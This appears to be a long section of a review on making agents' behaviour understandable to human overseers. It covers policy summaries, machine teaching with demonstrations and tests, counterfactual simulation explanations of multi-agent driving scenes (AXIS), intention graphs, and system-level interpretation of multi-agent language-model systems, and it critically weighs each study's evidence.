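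The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two afterwards. The player may have absorbed something that nobody can put into words, as experts often do, or may have found the two moves by ordinary calculation or by looking for unnatural moves.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test. A person looks at new board positions and predicts whether the concept is present in each, and the researchers compare these predictions with the machine's own answers. For AlphaZero, the correct answers would come from v. The test should include positions without the concept, because a player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would probably see the concept in those too.

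Schut and colleagues didn't try to explain the concepts in words, partly because describing a new idea requires using the names of old ones. Language models can now produce such descriptions easily, but the descriptions aren't necessarily good. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) evaluates eight language models and finds that their explanations of chess moves often rest on surface observations instead of ideas that carry over to other continuations. It proposes BinProp, a method that first finds reusable concepts and then uses them to explain moves in ordinary language. A player could at least state and check an explanation of this kind.

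### Showing selected moments

The grandmasters were trying to improve their own chess, but an overseer more often wants to know how an agent behaves across many situations without watching it for hours. Researchers therefore make policy summaries, which are short selections of an agent's behaviour.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) chose which moments of an agent's play to show people by the gap between the agent's best and worst action values. Torrey and Taylor's teacher had used the same measure to decide when to advise an artificial learner. The *HIGHLIGHTS* program let an agent play 50 games of Pac-Man, found the five moments with the largest gaps and showed each in a clip of 40 steps.

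They tested this on 40 people, using three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. People watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which one should play for them. They picked the better agent more often with these highlights than with random clips or clips from the beginning of play. Clips from the beginning were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on and seemed about to get caught.

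People's confidence did not reliably reflect how well they chose. When comparing one pair of agents, people chose better with highlights than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers don't realise what a short summary has left out.

A second version of the program avoids showing several similar moments. In a test with 48 people, it made the hardest choice, between the agents with 200 and 400 games of training, easier. Many people mentioned a clip in which the weaker agent's Pac-Man got eaten. The program had included this clip because it differed from the others.

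However, the program relies on the agent's own judgement of which moments matter. A badly trained agent may not recognise a dangerous situation, so its summary could omit the moments that would reveal the agent's poor training. Amir and Amir suggest combining the judgements of several agents.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes summaries that list critical states or landmarks, the intermediate goals that an agent tries to reach. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, used a language model to write summaries of agents' behaviour, and 75.5% of participants preferred these to summaries made of demonstrations. But Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed that a preference is weak evidence of understanding.

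### Ruling out wrong guesses

Highlights don't depend on what the viewer already believes. Machine teaching starts from an assumption about how the learner thinks and picks the examples that should lead such a learner to the right answer. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem like this:

choose T to maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*), with |T| = k

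T is a set of k examples of the agent's behaviour, and M is the assumed model of the person. π̂(T, M) is the policy that such a person would expect the agent to follow after seeing T. π* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how well the two policies match.

Researchers usually assume that people infer a robot's priorities by watching what it does. Inferring the rewards that would explain observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

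In an example adapted from *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and an extra m points for crossing a patch of mud. The person being taught knows that steps and mud affect the robot's score but doesn't know m.

In the first demonstration, the direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one patch of mud, so its total penalty is 6 + m, where m is the penalty for mud, measured in steps. The robot takes an 8-step detour instead. If it always chooses the route with the lowest total penalty, then 8 ≤ 6 + m, so m is at least 2. In the second demonstration, the detour takes 10 steps and the robot goes through the mud, so 6 + m ≤ 10 and m is at most 4.

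The person now knows that m is between 2 and 4. A useful third demonstration would offer a detour of 3 extra steps. If the robot takes it, m is between 3 and 4, and if the robot crosses the mud, m is between 2 and 3. A detour of 1 or 5 extra steps would teach nothing, because the person could already predict what the robot would do.

Each comparison between the robot's route and an alternative gives an inequality of this form:

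w · (μ − μ′) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of rewards for each feature, μ is the amount of each feature in the robot's route, and μ′ is the amount in the alternative. In the first demonstration, w = (−m, −1), the robot's route has 0 patches of mud and 8 steps, and the alternative has 1 patch and 6 steps. The formula gives m − 2 ≥ 0, as before.

In Lee and colleagues' version, the penalty for crossing a patch of mud equals that for exactly 3 steps, so a detour of 3 extra steps would tie with crossing the mud. Such a detour is also impossible on their grid, where a detour between two squares always adds an even number of steps. The robot could instead narrow the range for m with wider stretches of mud. Three patches carry a penalty of 9 points, so it would take a detour of 8 extra steps but not one of 10. These two choices would show that m is between 2.67 and 3.33.

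Demonstrations can't fully reveal a robot's rewards. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) points out that different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. For example, doubling the penalties for both steps and mud would change none of the robot's routes. This particular ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict where the robot will go.

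### People who copy instead

The calculation depends on correctly assuming how the person reasons. Lage and colleagues compared the program's assumption with a simpler one they call imitation learning, in which people look for the most similar example and predict the same action. In simulations, a summary chosen for one kind of reasoning generally worked badly for a learner that used the other.

They then tested 147 people on two tasks. In one, an agent chose drugs based on six blood measurements, and in the other, an agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles. Each person saw a summary designed either for imitation or for inferring rewards, then predicted nine further actions.

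| Task | Summary for imitation | Summary for inferring rewards | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing drugs | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Moving on the grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the drug task, 78% of people described some form of imitation, and only one described inferring what the agent was trying to achieve. The summary designed for imitation worked significantly better in that task. On the grid, 27% described inferring rewards, 15% described imitation, and the other answers were too vague to classify. The choice of summary made no difference on the grid.

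People who inferred rewards on the grid predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who imitated. This may not mean that switching to inferring rewards would help anyone, since people who understood the task well may have been more likely to think about rewards.

People also based their guesses on features that the agent ignored. Some participants thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the instructions explained that it responded only to tile colours. A demonstration can rule out a wrong guess only if the program includes that guess among the possibilities.

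### Tests and remedial lessons

One remedy is to check what the person has learned and adjust the lessons. Lee and colleagues' program keeps a large collection of possible beliefs about the robot's rewards, each weighted by how likely the person is to hold it. After a demonstration, the program lowers the weights of beliefs that would have led to a different route, reducing them more the further off they are. When the person gives a wrong answer on a test, the program uses it to correct the weights again.

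The lessons then go as follows.

1. The robot demonstrates one point, such as the upper and lower limits on the cost of mud.
2. The person predicts the robot's route in a new layout.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the program shows the correct route, gives a simpler demonstration of the missed point and sets another test.
4. If that answer is wrong too, the program continues with tests and corrections until the person gets one right.

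Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analysed the results of 204, divided equally among three kinds of teaching. The baseline group saw only demonstrations, which the program chose in advance using an earlier machine-teaching method. A second group also took tests and saw the correct answers, and a third received the full method, which added remedial lessons. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in each group, so the third group didn't simply get more teaching.

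Each participant learned about two robots, one that delivered packages and one that could fetch a skateboard to move with less effort. The researchers disguised mud and other objects as coloured shapes so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud. At the end, each participant predicted each robot's route in six new layouts.

The researchers scored the answers by regret:

regret = reward for the robot's best route − reward for the person's route

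Suppose the best route takes 6 steps through one patch of mud and loses 9 points. A person who predicts a 10-step detour, which loses 10 points, has a regret of 1, while one who predicts the best route has a regret of 0. Regret is therefore smaller for a near miss than for a serious misunderstanding.

Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with remedial lessons as well. The 43% reduction from the first figure to the last is statistically significant. Most of it came from the harder skateboard task, where average regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

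The middle group didn't differ significantly from either of the others. It's unclear how much the remedial lessons contributed, since the largest part of the improvement appeared once people took any tests. The baseline group also hadn't practiced predicting routes before the final tests, so the other groups may have done better partly because they were used to the task.

The errors were also fairly small in absolute terms. Lee and colleagues scale the rewards so that each step the delivery robot takes subtracts about 0.21 points. If they measured regret on the same scale, the average of 0.18 in the delivery task is less than the penalty for one wasted step.

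People in the three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot, so the ratings did not reflect a real improvement. Ratings were also misleading in Wang and colleagues' study, where participants overrated explanations that gave no information about a faulty camera. In the skateboard task, the middle group even found its lessons less usable than the baseline group found its own. Several people in the middle group wanted more demonstrations, and Lee and colleagues suspect that people get frustrated when they learn they are wrong but get no further help.

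### Studying mistakes

Showing people mistakes may correct a misconception better than showing them correct demonstrations. In mathematics classes, pupils who explain and correct somebody else's wrong answer tend to remember the material better later. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tried this with a similar delivery robot and the skateboard robot.

Everyone saw the same demonstrations and took tests on the same layouts, but the tests had three forms. A control group predicted the robot's route. A second group also explained its predictions in writing. A third group saw a wrong route, explained the error, and then gave and explained the right one. Narayan took the wrong routes from common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data. One wrong route cuts through mud on the way to a package, as the robot would if the penalty for mud were smaller than the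 penalty for two steps.

Thirty of the 39 participants returned about a day later for a second test. Narayan had predicted that studying mistakes would produce more correct routes, lower regret, better retention of both, higher ratings of understanding and greater mental effort. The data supported none of these six hypotheses.

Narayan nevertheless concludes that the new methods appear to improve retention. Between the two tests, the number of correct routes rose slightly in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the control group. But these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct routes and p = 0.23 for regret). The group that only explained its predictions had the largest fall in regret, but it had lost 5 of its 13 members by the second test. These results justify a larger study, but they are weak evidence that the methods improve retention.

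The null results also leave open whether studying mistakes helps. Narayan estimates that detecting an effect would take at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40, but these groups began with 12 to 14. Some participants wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may not have studied the mistakes.

Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about the costs and rewards of different features, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. Narayan takes this as support for the assumption behind machine teaching. The result does support that assumption for this kind of task, in which people know the relevant features and can see the whole map. The drug task in Lage and colleagues' study was less transparent, and almost everyone who described a method in that task copied.

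### Predicting, spotting failures and correcting

A person who has completed such lessons can predict the robot's route in new layouts somewhat better. This may also help an overseer notice when the robot departs from its usual policy. Someone who knows that the robot will take about 3 extra steps to avoid mud should be suspicious if it makes a 10-step detour around a single patch. Perhaps a sensor is reporting mud where there is none. Someone still learning would wrongly conclude from the detour that the robot's penalty for mud is extremely large, because the method treats every demonstration as the best possible route under the robot's rewards.

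The lessons are less useful if the agent's rewards are wrong. All these studies count the agent's choice as the right answer. If mud damages the robot's wheels and its designers set the penalty for mud too low, a person who recommends a safer detour gets a worse score. Treating the agent as correct is reasonable for AlphaZero, which is much stronger than any grandmaster, but the players got no practice in recognising its mistakes.

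An experiment with the video game Pong, described in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), came closer to what an overseer has to do. People saw critical states from two policies, one of which had trained for much longer. They then said whether they trusted each policy and in which situations they would take over from it.

To correct a policy, an overseer also needs a way to change it. A person who has learned that mud carries a penalty of 3 steps for the delivery robot can at least say what is wrong and ask for a higher penalty. If the robot runs on a neural network, its designers will usually have to retrain it with the new penalty, and this can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to mud.

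The overseer then has to judge the new policy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies this step with an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid with lava tiles. People gave the agent feedback, then assessed updated policies by reviewing demonstrations of them. For the delivery robot, the most useful demonstrations would be routes on which the old and new policies differ, because what the overseer learned earlier would lead to wrong predictions there.

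## Explaining several agents at once

Someone who has learned how the delivery robot weighs mud against extra steps can predict its route, because it is the only agent on the map. The rescue robots are harder to explain. If the medic stops at a doorway, its policy explains why it stops in that situation, but the engineer may have created the situation by leaving rubble there. The medic may also be waiting for something it expects the engineer to do.

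*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from driving. A car approaches a junction where a building blocks the view to the left. A second car, which has priority, stops for no visible reason. The first car infers that a third car must be coming from behind the building and stops too. An explanation has to mention all three cars, including the one the first car can't see.

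### What would have happened otherwise

AXIS changes what one agent did and simulates the rest of the scene. It relies on the counterfactual account of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces mainly to the philosopher David Lewis. In the simplest version, one event causes another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. Lewis also allowed an event to cause another through a chain of events linked in this way. If the medic waited because of the rubble, and the rescue was late because the medic waited, then the rubble caused the late rescue.

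The simple test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. In an example from Andreas and Günther's *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window. If either hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it, so the test implies that neither throw broke the window. The usual repair, which Andreas and Günther (2022) describe elsewhere, is to test each cause as if the other were absent. If Billy hadn't thrown, the breakage would have depended on Suzy, so her throw counts as a cause, and so does his by the same reasoning.

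Backup agents cause a similar problem. In the encyclopedia's example, one assassin shoots a dictator and a second holds fire only because the first has shot. Without the first assassin, the second would have killed the dictator anyway. A rescue team with a spare engineer would have the same problem, because if the engineer that cleared a doorway were removed, the spare might clear it instead.

Most events also have far more causes than anyone wants to hear about. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose that people choose among them by imagining many alternatives and picking the factor that goes most closely with the outcome. In each imagined case, a factor keeps its real value with probability s and is otherwise drawn afresh from its usual odds:

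P(x is imagined) = s · δ(x) + (1 − s) · P(x)

Here δ(x) is 1 if x really happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins if the first is green and the second is blue. One in ten balls in the first box is green, and four in ten in the second are blue. She draws both colours and wins. If s is 0.5, green comes up in 55% of the imagined games and blue in 70%. The correlation with winning is 0.72 for green and 0.52 for blue, so people should give more credit to the unlikely green ball.

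If either ball had been enough to win, the correlations would be 0.44 for green and 0.60 for blue. Both balls still count as causes, so the model handles this hard case, but now the more likely ball counts as the stronger cause. Quillien and Lucas report that people's judgements in earlier experiments reversed in the same way.

### How AXIS questions a simulator

AXIS needs a simulator that can run a scene forward with every agent in it. When a person asks why an agent did something, the program goes through these steps.

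1. It turns the recorded scene into text, including positions, speeds and named manoeuvres such as "change left".
2. A language model chooses a query for the simulator.
3. The simulator runs the altered scene, and the program turns the result into text. This includes the agent's rewards, for example for reaching its goal quickly.
4. The language model writes a provisional explanation.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat up to ten times, or until the model replies that it has enough information. It then writes a final explanation from everything so far.

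There are four kinds of query. "Add" puts a new agent into the scene, and "remove" takes one out from the start. "What if" makes an agent carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a chosen time. "What" only looks up what an agent was doing.

In one scene, car 0 is driving in the right-hand lane when car 1 cuts in from the left and brakes sharply to turn right. Car 0 moves to the left lane. Car 2 is giving way nearby. The person asks why car 0 changed lanes.

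| Query | Result | Language model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What was car 1 doing at time 40? | Changing to the right lane | Car 1 was merging into car 0's lane |
| Remove car 1 | Car 0 stays in its lane | Car 0 was responding to car 1 |
| What if car 0 had kept to its lane from time 40? | Both cars continue in the same lane | This would have been less safe and less efficient |
| What was car 2 doing at time 60? | Giving way | Car 2 had no influence |

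The final explanation was that car 0 changed lanes because car 1 had blocked its path and slowed it down. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave nearly the opposite reason, that car 1 had moved ahead and created space.

The conclusion about car 2 is probably right, but the language model didn't test it in this exchange. It looked up what car 2 was doing but never removed the car.

AXIS is also much simpler than the theory behind it. The language model picks a few changes and weighs the results in words, rather than sampling many alternatives or calculating a correlation. Each "remove" query names a single agent, so the hard case remains a problem. If two cars had cut in front of car 0 and either would have made it change lanes, removing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Testing every combination of removals would solve this, but four other cars already give 2⁴ = 16 combinations,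 counting the original scene.

### Ten scenes and five models

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten simulated driving scenes with up to five cars. In five scenes everyone drove sensibly, in two another driver behaved irrationally, and three had a hidden car. Five language models from 2024 and 2025 explained the scenes, first from the recording alone and then with AXIS. The table shows each model's score without AXIS, then with it.

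| Model | Perceived correctness (1–5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation at all, the predictions were right 56% of the time for goals and 53% for actions.

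Gyevnár and colleagues report that perceived correctness rose by at least 7.7% for every model and goal prediction by 23% for four. Both figures are relative gains. The 23% is the smallest of the four gains and belongs to GPT-4.1, whose score rose by 14 percentage points, or three more right answers out of only 22 questions. The 7.7% is slightly too high, since DeepSeek-R1's perceived correctness rose from 3.73 to 4.00, which is about 7%.

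The gains in correctness are also hard to separate from a selection effect. For AXIS, the researchers used the explanation from whichever round had the best combined ratings for correctness and reader preference, while the models alone had one attempt per question. Picking the best of several attempts raises the average even if the simulator contributes nothing. A real user couldn't choose this way, because rating correctness requires an expert's account of the scene. The prediction scores are less affected because they weren't used to select the explanations.

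AXIS did best when everyone drove sensibly and worse when drivers were irrational or cars were hidden, which are the cases where an overseer most needs an explanation. The language models mostly ignored irrational driving and never tried forcing a car to act irrationally. When cars were hidden, the models either missed the hidden cause or treated every other car as hidden.

### A language model as judge

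In these tests, the language model Claude 3.5 both rated the explanations and made the predictions, and no people took part. It judged correctness by comparing the explanations with the researchers' own accounts. The results therefore show how useful the explanations are to a language model. They would be good evidence if the recipient were another agent, such as a teacher trying to find out why its learner stopped, but they are weaker evidence of how useful the explanations would be to a human overseer.

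The judge's written reasons suggest that it applies different standards than people do. It often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details that many readers would find superfluous. Gyevnár and colleagues also suspect that the judge handled the longer explanations from o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 poorly because these mentioned so many causes. People might have the same difficulty, but finding out would take a test with people, which the researchers recommend.

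In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models both read a model's explanation and predict its answers to altered versions of a question, so the researchers can compare the two sets of predictions.

Another approach relies less on ratings. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edit the prompt that produced a language model's behaviour and check whether the behaviour changes. They then ask other agents to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

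AXIS would suit a similar test. The researchers could hold back some simulations, give a person the explanation and ask what happens if car 1 disappears. Asking for car 0's goal doesn't test whether the person understands how the cars affect each other, because someone can know where a car is going without knowing which other car made it change lanes.

### When the simulator is wrong

All of this assumes that the simulator is accurate, both about the physical world and about how every agent would respond to a change. Suppose simulated drivers keep a greater distance than real ones. If the program removes car 1, car 0 might still change lanes because of a slower car further ahead. The explanation would then wrongly rule out car 1 as the cause, and nothing in the text would reveal the error.

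An overseer can first replay the scene unchanged and compare the result with the recording. A mismatch is a clear warning, but a match is only modestly reassuring, because the altered scenes may contain situations nobody has recorded. If the agents act partly at random, one replay per query also isn't enough.

Artificial agents are easier to simulate than human drivers because the simulator can run their actual policies and only has to approximate their surroundings. Approximating the surroundings is easy for a grid of rooms and much harder for a real collapsed building.

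### Removing the teacher's advice

In an invented example, the rescue team's teacher tells the medic to wait outside a room, and the medic waits. The overseer wants to know whether the medic waited because of the advice, so the program deletes the message and replays the scene.

If the medic now goes in, the advice made the difference. If it still waits, the advice may yet have been enough on its own, because there is also rubble in the doorway. The overseer needs four replays:

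| | Rubble in the doorway | Doorway clear |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait | Waits | Waits |
| No advice | Waits | Goes in |

Here either the rubble or the advice is enough to stop the medic. Only the advice to the medic should be deleted. Removing the teacher would also remove its advice to the engineer, and the medic might then wait because the engineer was late.

Suppose that another medic waits in all four replays because it has a habit of stopping at doorways, possibly learned from earlier advice. Removing the teacher from the scene doesn't remove the habit, because training on the advised moves has already changed the medic's network. A medic trained with Guo and colleagues' method might also be following advice stored in its tree. The overseer could delete that advice too, but the neural policy would remain.

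To find out whether teaching caused the habit, researchers would have to train one medic from scratch with the advice and another without it, and repeat this several times because training varies by chance. Cloud and colleagues' control learners served the same purpose. Retraining takes far more computation than a replay. Checking a log of past advice is easier, but researchers can't tell from it whether the medic would have learned to wait by itself.

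### What the action was for

Replays can identify which agent made a difference without showing what its action was meant to achieve. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) starts from that purpose. In its main example, a self-driving car is about to change lanes when another car suddenly merges. The self-driving car brakes hard, though it could have slowed gently or expected the other car to yield.

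The method builds a graph from recordings of the car's behaviour. Each link gives the probability of taking an action in one state and ending up in another:

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

The researcher lists possible desires, such as avoiding a collision. The car's intention to fulfil a desire is the total probability of the paths that fulfil it. If the car brakes 80% of the time in this state and braking avoids a collision 90% of the time, that path contributes 0.72. The explanation is then that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions.

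A low number may mean that the car isn't trying or that the goal is out of reach. To help tell these apart, Montese calculates the highest intention the car could have if it always chose the best action for that desire. In this example, the maximum is 0.9 if braking is the best choice, so 0.72 suggests a real effort. On ice, braking might work only 30% of the time, so even a car that always braked would reach only 0.3.

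Montese and colleagues have applied the graphs to real driving data, and the method doesn't need a simulator. Work on how a car ranks several desires, such as safety over changing lanes, is still in progress. The merging car appears in the graph only as part of the state, so the graph can't be used to replay the scene without that car. An overseer would want both kinds of explanation, one for the purpose of braking and one for how the merging car contributed to it.

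### Explaining the whole system

Systems built from several language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining each model separately is useful but not enough, for three reasons.

One agent's error can affect the decisions of others. Suppose the engineer misreads a room at step 1, the teacher updates its map at step 3 and advises the medic at step 5, and the medic gets stuck at step 8. Each later decision was sensible given the information behind it, so explaining the medic's last move won't reveal that the engineer misread the room.

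Explanations of different parts are also hard to combine. One tool highlights the important areas of an image, another highlights the important words in a prompt, and a log lists the actions taken. These outputs have no common scale for deciding which part caused the failure. Finally, a busy system handles many requests at once, so investigators may not know which records relate to the one that failed.

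Zhu and colleagues also criticise SHAP, a popular method that assigns credit by comparing results with and without each component. If every part of a chain is essential, removing any one just breaks the chain. The same objection applies to AXIS's "remove" query. If the program removes the only engineer, the overseer learns only that the medic can't get past rubble alone. The overseer would learn more if the program changed one of the engineer's actions or messages. For agents that communicate in text, a program could edit one message in the log and rerun everything after it.

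*Position*, a later paper from 2026 by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, proposes a framework called ATLIS. Light monitoring runs all the time, and unusual behaviour triggers a deeper investigation of the agents' memory, communication and internal workings. In the paper's case study, a medical system's referrals to palliative care begin to diverge. The investigation traces this to the weight the system gives to items in its memory and to a handoff between components. An explanation of any single output would miss these causes.

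Zhu and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, and to test them first on systems with planted faults. In the rescue team, a tester could plant a false corridor in the teacher's map and measure whether overseers find it sooner with an explanation than with the logs alone.
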